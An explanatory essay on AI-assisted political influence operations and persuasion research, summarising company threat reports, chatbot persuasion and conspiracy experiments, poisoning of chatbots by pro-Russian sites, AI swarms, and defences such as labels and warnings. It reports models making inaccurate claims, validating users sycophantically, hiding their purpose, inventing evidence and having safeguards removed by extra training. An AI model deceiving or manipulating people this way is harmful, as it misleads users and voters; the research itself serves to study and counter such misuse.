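AI companies can see inside influence operations because the operators type their plans into the companies' products. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of what they find, and grade most operations on the Breakout Scale. The scale runs from 1, for material that stays within one community on one platform, to 6. An operation reaches 4 when mainstream media carry its material. The grades measure how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it.

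Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All nine used its Claude models, but none used its most capable ones.

| Who ran it, according to Anthropic | What they used Claude for | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Scripts, staff contracts and forged documents, alongside a radio station's daily output | 4 |
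| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Articles and on-screen captions for several countries | None given |
| Three Iranian state institutions | Campaign plans, false identities and posts in several languages | 3 |
| One person in rural Bangladesh | Invented news for livestreams, in fixed batches | 3 |
| An operator linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates | Reports under a copied charity's name, and testimony for UN speakers | 3 |
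| A French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| A Turkish technology company | A system for running about 1,000 fake accounts in Malaysia | 2 |
| Members of an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Live conversations under a cloned activist's account | 2 |
| One marketer in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | 1 |

Most of the material drew little or no engagement from real people. Anthropic found that it reached the most people when radio and television stations with existing audiences broadcast it. The French agency wrote in about 20 languages and ran more than 250 accounts to comment on its own articles, yet few real people seem to have responded. But Anthropic caught that operation early, and it might have found more readers if it had continued.

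OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian operation, caught by the company, that came close to a controlled comparison of how follower count affects a tweet's reach. A user generated seven tweets from one prompt, and six different accounts each posted one of them. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. The tweets were not identical, so wording may have mattered a little, but OpenAI reasonably concluded that follower count mattered much more.

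Operators have also reached people through news sites that already have readers. In the same report, OpenAI describes a Russian operation that published articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen and probably does not exist. The operation's Facebook pages had few followers, but OpenAI graded the operation a low 4 because of the articles.

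The most successful cases came in October 2026, when OpenAI rated one Russian operation a 5 and an Iranian one a 4 (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium outlets, though the articles often drew few comments. The Russians ran a fake think tank, the Social Research Center, that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The local researchers it employed produced most of its original content and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. AI helped with the fake director, the forgeries and the management.

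During anti-government protests in Bolivia, the same Russians released a fake recording in which a supposed water company employee said the government was about to cut off supplies to La Paz. The protests gave the story what the Army's old booklet had called fertile ground. The government denied the story. Johnson connects the high grades with denials and fact-checks of this kind, which show that officials and journalists had noticed a story and were worried by it, but not how many Bolivians believed it. The denial itself may also have added to the measured reach.

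These reports probably give a distorted picture of AI propaganda, because companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic, for example, says it picked the most notable ones. Companies also can't see operations that run models on their own computers. In one case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concluded that the wider effort still relied on hundreds of staff, along with thousands of fake accounts and its own locally run models.

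Other reports from 2026 have similar findings. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese attempts to enter American arguments about data centres and technology under false identities, and OpenAI graded one of these operations 1. In February, Google's investigators had not yet seen propagandists gain any "breakthrough capabilities" from AI, according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move to "industrial-scale" use of AI by attackers. That phrase covers hackers as well as propagandists, and it refers to how much they use AI, not what they achieve with it.

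### Articles written for chatbots

Some propagandists may be writing articles for AI systems to read. If a chatbot learns from a false article, or finds it while searching the web, it may repeat the claim to people who would never have visited the site. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project called this practice "LLM grooming". Its example was the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian sites that publish enormous numbers of articles and have few human visitors.

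That March the ratings company NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to its test questions. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLM grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8% cited the Pravda sites, mostly on questions that reliable sources had hardly covered. NewsGuard's higher figure is not surprising, because it chose claims the network was known to push. Neither result shows that the network's owners intended to reach chatbots, or that such answers changed anyone's mind. Both tests date from 2025, and companies have since changed their models and how they search.

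When a chatbot cites a fake news site, users who trust the chatbot may trust the site too, so a propagandist can influence them without building a following.

### Text fitted to one reader

Political consultants have promised for years to send each voter the argument most likely to persuade them. AI makes it cheap to write all those versions, but the measured benefit of tailoring has usually been small.

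*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of personalised AI persuasion, found that giving models personal information about the people they were talking to added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found in 2024 that GPT-4's messages were persuasive, but no more so when tailored to the reader's age, politics and other characteristics. But Almog Simchon and two colleagues, also in 2024, reported that political advertisements matched to people's personalities worked somewhat better than unmatched ones.

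A stronger result came from Francesco Salvi and colleagues, who had people debate either GPT-4 or another person online. In debates where one side was more persuasive, GPT-4 was that side 64% of the time if it had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and party. Without those facts, it did not do significantly better than humans. Personal details may help more in a debate, where a model can adapt its replies, than in a single message. But this was one experiment with 900 people, and the much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues also used conversations.

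Operators evidently expect tailoring to work. The Turkish company's system split Malaysia into its 222 constituencies and used census data and millions of voter records to identify divisions over race, religion and royalty. The French agency rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different countries. Nobody has measured whether either approach persuaded more people than a single version would have.

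The experiments mostly left out the effect of adapting a message to the reader's language and local circumstances. A person who reads only Bengali can't be persuaded by an English article, however well it matches their personality. So translation and local detail may matter more than knowing the individual reader, at least for a foreign operation that previously lacked people who knew the language.

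Propagandists do not always hide their use of AI. *Generative Propaganda*, an interview study in Taiwan and India with the same title as the DC Weekly paper, found that Indian influencers and consultants often made their use of AI obvious to reduce reputational and legal risks. They wanted to persuade people, not to deceive them about who was speaking.

### Conversations with voters

Unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot can answer its reader's objections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether this matters in elections. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 people in the United States exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the models, which included versions of GPT and DeepSeek, to be polite and stick to facts.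 They ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland before the 2025 elections there, and in Massachusetts on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris model moved towards Harris by 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, about four times the typical effect of television-style advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Harris supporters moved less when they talked to the pro-Trump model. In Canada and Poland, people who had opposed a candidate moved about ten points towards that candidate. The scale measures how strongly people prefer one candidate, so a ten-point move does not mean that one voter in ten switched. Most Americans already had firm opinions about Trump, which may explain why they moved less than Canadians and Poles.

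Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Most of the modern lessons against misinformation did not last as well.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes an AI model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the strongest available in early 2025.

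| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o, 52% more with GPT-4.5 |
| Extra training aimed at persuasion | Up to 51% more persuasive |
| Better instructions | Up to 27% more persuasive |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | About 1.6 percentage points |
| Personal information about the listener | Less than 1 percentage point |

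The most effective instruction was to give the listener as many facts and as much evidence as possible. Moral appeals and other techniques from psychology had less effect. When the researchers combined the most effective methods, opinions moved by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

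The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The researchers had the models' 466,769 claims fact-checked. With GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when the instructions called for lots of information. In the most persuasive combination, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% for a model with basic instructions. A model that has to produce many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones. These results do not prove that the false claims persuaded people, since the true ones in the same conversations may have worked just as well.

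Lin and colleagues also found that their models persuaded mainly with facts and evidence, and became much less persuasive when told not to use them. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-wing candidate made more false claims than those arguing for the other side. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai discussed the experiments in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. Nature Asia (2025) quotes them as saying that a model can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

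These results pose a problem for lessons in spotting tricks. A chatbot can present ten relevant facts and omit the other side's without using name calling, plain folks or any other device that a pupil can see in the text. This selective use of facts is card stacking, which modern courses leave out. Learning facts from a chatbot isn't always harmful, though. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026) reports a benefit.

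Research on newer models suggests that persuasive ability varies between companies. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models released in late 2025 and found Claude the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructions to give more information, which had worked best in Hackenburg's study less than a year earlier, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT substantially less so. The 2025 figures may therefore not hold for the models of late 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation.

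The participants in all these experiments had agreed to take part and kept talking until the end. Lin's participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. This could have put them on guard or made them more willing to listen to a machine they thought had no stake in the result. An influence operation would hide its purpose, and most of the people it approached would ignore it.

The closest real case in the company reports is the Iranian opposition operation. Its operators cloned an activist's Telegram account, had Claude copy the style of about 8,400 of the activist's posts, and used it to talk politics with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know that AI was involved. This gave the operators an existing audience, so they did not have to build their own. Anthropic has no measure of whether the conversations changed anyone's opinion.

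### The warning about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that the next step is many agents working together. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared aim while varying their wording, adjust to how people respond, work across several platforms and need little human supervision. The 22 authors include David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, who worked on the voter experiments, and Sander van der Linden, who helped develop the inoculation games.

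In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Gary Marcus, Schroeder and Jonas Kunst compare a swarm less to a megaphone than to a "coordinated social organism". Older networks of automated accounts repeated the same message, so platforms could find them by looking for copies. Members of a swarm could join a local parents' group, talk about school meals for months and only later begin to agree with each other about a candidate.

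The argument is that most of us can't check most claims, so we partly rely on what others seem to think. A swarm could imitate those others without having to win any arguments, because a person who thinks all the neighbours have changed their minds may change too, or keep quiet. Schroeder and colleagues also fear coordinated harassment, false material in the data that trains future models, and a public that no longer knows what to trust. An operation could cause this general scepticism without persuading anyone of anything.

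There is some experimental evidence that AI can help create a false impression of agreement. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes an experiment on campaigns that post one message many times. Readers became more likely to think that many people held the view when AI had reworded the message for each post, but not when the copies were identical. The researchers chose the posts that readers saw, so the experiment can't show whether posts from a fake crowd would get people's attention on a busy platform.

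Existing operations already have several features of a swarm. The Iranian opposition group's agents shared memory files containing approved sources and banned words, which let them produce material without a person directing each session. The operator in Bangladesh had software that generated stories and scheduled videos a month ahead. The Turkish company's accounts behaved normally for a while before it put them to political use. But none of Anthropic's nine cases fits the whole definition of a swarm. A committee approved the Iranian group's output, and the Bangladeshi system followed a fixed timetable whatever its viewers did.

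### Whether attention and trust set the limit

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the opposite case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that false stories were already cheap to produce and plentiful before AI, and that most people saw few of them because they got their news from familiar outlets and weren't looking for anything else. On this view, propaganda reaches people who want it, so ten times as many articles won't attract ten times as many readers. Better writing won't spread false stories much further either, since people seldom share them for the quality of the writing.

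The Internet Research Agency's record fits this argument. Its material reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 election, a figure that includes people who scrolled past a single post. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans with the Twitter posts they could have seen. They found that 1% of these people accounted for 70% of the exposure to the agency's accounts, and that most of the exposed people were strong Republicans. They found no measurable link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting, though the study covered only Twitter and could have missed a small effect.

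The AI cases up to 2026 mostly fit this pattern too. Tweets from the same batch did well or badly depending on who posted them, and the widest reach came through existing broadcasters. The Social Research Center did best when it hired real people and gave journalists something to report.

Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI accounts post more than 1,700 comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. Some accounts pretended to be a trauma counsellor or a victim of abuse. According to the researchers' draft, readers credited these comments with changing their minds several times as often as comments by ordinary users. The forum's moderators and the university condemned the deception, and the researchers did not publish the full study. The accounts had begun with no followers, so readers were responding to the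 writing rather than to an established reputation. However, the forum's members had asked for arguments and read replies carefully, so they were an unusually receptive audience.

The effect of persuasive conversation therefore depends on how many people the persuader can get to talk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million voters oppose a candidate, that a ten-minute conversation with an AI model wins over one in ten of those who have it, and that a third of those won over still hold the new view a month later. If a stranger uses the model to run a fake account and gets one voter in a thousand to talk for that long, it wins over 100 people, about 33 of them for at least a month. If the model is instead a chatbot that all million voters already ask for advice, and its owner or somebody who has tampered with it gives it the same aim, it wins over 100,000, about 33,000 of them for at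 least a month. Simon, Altay and Mercier's objection is strong for the fake account, but much weaker for a chatbot that people already trust.

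## Defences tested against AI persuasion

### Labels

A simple defence against persuasive AI is to tell people that a machine wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. GPT-4o wrote a message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and 1,601 Americans each read one message. Some saw a label naming an expert AI model as the author, some saw one naming a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label.

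The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, yet their opinions moved as far as those of people who saw no label, give or take about two points. They also thought the message was just as accurate and were just as willing to share it. Older people were a partial exception. Their opinions moved about three points less when the label named an AI than when it named a human expert.

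The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, so readers who ignored the label came to no harm, and the experiment can't show whether a label would help people discount false text. Some earlier studies had seemed more promising. In one, described in the 2024 survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, people judged arguments less persuasive when a label said AI had written them. But people can call an argument weak and still change their minds because of it.

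Labels on social media can change what people believe, though not always for the better. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment on claims illustrated with pictures. When a label identified a picture as AI-generated, people were less likely to believe the claim, whether it was true or false. They also became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* reports a similar result from 433 people who rated posts about food safety and disease. By contrast, *It Works When It Works* reports two experiments on political images in which people understood the labels, but the labels did not lead them to rate the images as less true.

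AI labels tell readers who or what made an item, but some readers treat this as information about whether the item is true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that when only some items carry a warning, people trust the others more, even after the labelling policy has been explained to them. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect. It matters because no platform can label everything that AI makes, and influence operations have the most reason to avoid labels.

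### The European rules

The European Union has nevertheless made disclosure compulsory. Article 50 of its AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and a law that postponed some of the Act's other deadlines left most of this article unchanged, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with AI. Companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Anyone who publishes a deepfake (a realistic fake image, recording or video made with AI) or certain AI-written text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI was used.

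Companies with generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, according to the consultancy EY. Deepfakes made before August need no label, the law firm Reed Smith notes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested the EU's label design on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July, just before the EU's rules took effect. Each person discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to win support for the policy with facts and evidence. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, and by 13.1 points with a label shown on a card before the chat and in a banner throughout it.

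People learned almost nothing new from the label. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore limit their conclusion to chatbots. A label might do more in a social media feed, where readers often don't know who or what wrote a post.

### Learning to spot AI content

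If people still change their minds when they know they are talking to a machine, learning to recognise AI writing won't protect them from its arguments. Recognising AI could help more when the deception is about who is speaking, as with a faked recording of a general or a large group of made-up neighbours.

Untrained people are often poor at spotting deepfakes. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British study in which 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. People who watched only genuine videos were almost as likely to report something odd as people whose set included a fake, so their suspicion had little to do with whether a fake was present.

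Training can help people tell real images from AI-made ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts classified 72% of images correctly before a course and about 81% afterwards, though the true gain could be anywhere from three to fifteen points. Accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, so the course had not simply taught analysts to call everything fake. If half the images were real, accuracy on the fakes rose by only about four points, and the main benefit was that analysts rejected fewer genuine pictures.

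Practice with feedback also helped in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), where 254 Czech speakers compared pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. Those told after each answer whether they were right became more accurate and better at judging how sure to be. Many had begun with wrong ideas, such as expecting AI text to be stiff.

Neither result shows that the skill lasts. People may forget it, as they did after most lessons on misinformation, and the fakes also change. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) notes that people are often advised to look for malformed hands, garbled lettering and inconsistent light. The researchers removed obvious defects from their AI pictures before testing anyone, and a propagandist could do the same. Someone who learned GPT-4o's habits in 2025 may have learned little about the models of late 2026. Unlike a printed list of telltale flaws,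 a course built on feedback can at least stay current by using new examples every few months.

Outside experiments, people often judge a recording without examining it for signs of AI. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions in Sudan's civil war to a cloned recording from March 2024, in which the army's commander seemed to plan attacks on civilians. Of 106 popular comments under one post of the recording, 82% expressed distrust, but only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI. Commenters more often attacked the person who had posted it or pointed to factual errors, and some accepted the recording as real and defended the commander. The most-liked comments on one post are weak evidence of Sudanese opinion in general, but they suggest that people can reject a fake for reasons that would also lead them to reject a genuine recording.

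Detecting a deepfake may not protect viewers from its influence. In *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, Petrova (2026) reports that fabricated clips reduced support for politicians even among viewers who suspected they were false, and that fact-checks did not undo all the damage.

### Warnings about what a chatbot wants

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group a card that included the EU label and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other groups. This group also argued back more and thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot.

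No influence operation would willingly disclose its model's instructions, so disclosure works as a defence only under an enforceable law. A warning from a third party doesn't need the operator's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a short paragraph saying that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked politics with a model instructed to change their minds. The warning reduced the change in opinion by about 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Adding which side the model would argue for gave no significant extra protection.

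The paragraph in effect warns against card stacking, which modern prebunking lessons leave out. Readers who assume a fact is missing don't need to find it.

General trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could easily be chance, and Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the protection was specific to political persuasion. They did not test whether people also resisted a model that gave honest, useful advice. Participants read the warning just before the conversation, so the experiments also don't show whether it would still work a month later or after people had seen it many times.

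*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson, in which people spent about fifteen minutes playing the part of an AI model in training, predicting words and earning rewards for responses. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI. All 274 participants then met a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no stated purpose, or recommended a hotel. The game reduced the chatbot's odds of success by 42%, but because the sample was small, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to two-thirds.

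Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game reduced persuasion for the charity as well as for the scam. They are somewhat reassured that players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the comparison group did. But the researchers had set up that chatbot to favour certain "Featured" hotels, so the higher rating is weak evidence of better judgement.

Warnings seem to work less well against a chatbot that agrees with the user. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted it less and thought it less objective, but they were just as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing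 to make amends.

This may be the most important gap in the evidence. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments the model argued against the user's starting opinion, except with people near the middle of the scale. People have a reason to welcome a warning about a chatbot that opposes them and to ignore one about a chatbot that flatters them. The experiments also differed in subject and model, so this explanation is only a guess. But many propagandists start by agreeing with their audience, as Coughlin did, and a warning tested only on opponents may not work on sympathisers.

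A method closer to McGuire's gives people practice in defending a belief. Koji Yatani, Simo Hosio and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that provides this practice through conversation. A small experiment comparing it with two traditional inoculation methods gave the idea some support.

### Chatbots that correct false beliefs

Chatbots can also be used to weaken false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported experiments with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, and GPT-4 Turbo responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

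*Just the Facts* (2026) analysed what the AI had written and what participants said about it, and linked larger falls in belief to factual argument, but not to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. It also describes the original effects, 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, as unusually large. A later paper, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to theories that are still developing.

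In these conversations, the chatbot discusses a theory only with someone who already knows it, whereas the wartime rumour columns could spread a rumour to readers who had not heard it. But the believer has to agree to talk. The study's participants were paid, and committed believers who distrust AI might never start such a conversation.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot can use the same method to spread conspiracy theories. Each of the 3,996 Americans in the study named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a 100-point scale.

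| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, instructed to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with permission to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4, with the same permission | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with the same permission | +16.1 | −25.3 |

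Except for the one required to be accurate, the models spread false beliefs about as well as they corrected them. Nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an automated fact-check. People had no good way to check a stream of claims during a conversation.

Two results are more encouraging. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. People who had heard the case for a theory were also hardly more willing to post in its favour, while those who had heard the case against it became much less willing. However, the correction came straight away and told people that the first chatbot had misled them. Victims of a real influence operation are seldom corrected so quickly or told that they were misled.

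In the experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further both towards false beliefs and away from them. A warning that makes people resist all chatbots could therefore protect them from misleading ones but also make honest ones less useful. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a similar effect among 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT was less successful at correcting a mistaken belief each person held about economic policy when they had first read a short message describing the model as politically biased against them.

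Whether a warning about AI persuasion helps or harms people depends on how often chatbots mislead them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 of every 100 conversations move someone 12 points towards the truth and the other 10 move someone 12 points away from it. The average conversation then improves accuracy by 9.6 points, and a warning that halved every effect would reduce this to 4.8. If 90 of the 100 conversations were misleading, the same warning would halve the average harm. A warning therefore makes most sense where someone has good reason to suspect manipulation, such as in an unsolicited political message, and least sense on every answer from an ordinary assistant.

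### Limits on models and accounts

Developers can make their models refuse to mislead people, which protects even those who never see a warning, but not all models refuse. Ordinary GPT-4o tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-5.2 to argue for the theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. On average, belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

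A simple instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, without making it significantly less effective at correcting them. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. In the rest, it still persuaded people to some extent by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion, so checking each sentence would reveal few errors.

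These limits apply only to people who use the developer's model as supplied. The researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards with extra training, and an operator who runs a model on private computers can do something similar. Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions also decides whether to ask for accuracy, so an influence operation would leave that instruction out. Only the developer can build in a restriction that an operator can't simply delete.

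Platforms can remove the accounts instead. In October 2023 a TikTok account posted recordings in a cloned voice of Omar al-Bashir, Sudan's former president, criticising the country's military leaders. TikTok removed the account after a BBC investigation. The removal prevented further posts from the account but didn't help people who had already heard the recordings. Its benefit is hard to measure because nobody can observe how far the recordings would otherwise have spread.

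### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help people who have been caught on a genuine recording. Once people know that AI can imitate voices, a politician can say that a real tape is a deepfake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander on trial who says that someone cloned the voice in a video of an unlawful order, a claim that can help him even if it doesn't convince the judges.

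The main evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five experiments on more than 15,000 Americans in 2021 and 2022. Participants either read a report about a real scandal over a former politician's offensive remarks or watched the video. Some then read a made-up statement in which the politician dismissed the story as false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and another blamed political opponents.

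Both versions worked against written reports. In the first experiment, 44% of people who saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial of this kind. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile. In the last experiment, the share who believed the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%, though the earlier experiments found no clear change in belief.

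False denials mostly failed when the evidence was video. The exception was in November 2022, when blaming opponents helped a politician whom viewers had seen on film. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. The researchers suggest that this growing familiarity, or partisanship increased by the recent elections, may explain the difference. The experiments ended before realistic AI video became easy to make, so false denials may now be more effective against video.

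AI may not be entirely to blame when politicians gain support by falsely calling a story misinformation. In one experiment, this won more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to use. A fact-check removed the benefit in the experiment that tested one, though that benefit was already small. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with saying nothing.

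A Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, tried the tactic in July 2023 by claiming that a leaked recording of him and other political figures was AI-generated. Investigators found that it was authentic. Mohamed examined 105 popular comments on Ardol's statement and found that only 1.9% accepted it. Many commenters thought AI could not have produced the conversation's overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. This was a reasonable argument in 2023, but it gets weaker as AI models improve.

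People can also dismiss genuine material even when nobody has claimed it is fake. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-generated. Those who did rated the outlet's quality about ten points lower and were less interested in its newsletter. Labels did little to correct the mistake.

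Teaching people about deepfakes could make it easier for liars to dismiss genuine footage as fake. The intelligence analysts' course seems to have avoided this problem, since the analysts became better at recognising real images. Other detection courses should have to show the same improvement, ideally in a test where a politician falsely claims that a genuine clip is fake.

### Records of where content came from

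Records of origin could help honest people prove that something is real. A camera or editing program can attach a digitally signed note to a file saying when and how it was made, and altering the note breaks the signature. AI generators can also hide a watermark, a pattern that software can detect, in the image or sound itself. The second draft of the EU's code of practice combined signed notes with watermarks, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Take Shape as Second Draft Code Released*. The finished code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's marking rules.

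These records don't depend on people noticing anything odd about a picture, so they can still work as fakes improve. But most existing files have no record, and a screenshot usually loses it, so a missing record proves nothing. Leaked recordings are a harder case. A signed record on Ardol's tape might have settled the argument, but it might also have identified the person who made the tape.

A record also cannot show that a message is honest. Mohamed found that most false material in the Sudanese war was either plain text or genuine footage shown in a misleading context. A perfect record would confirm that the footage was real, even though its caption was false.
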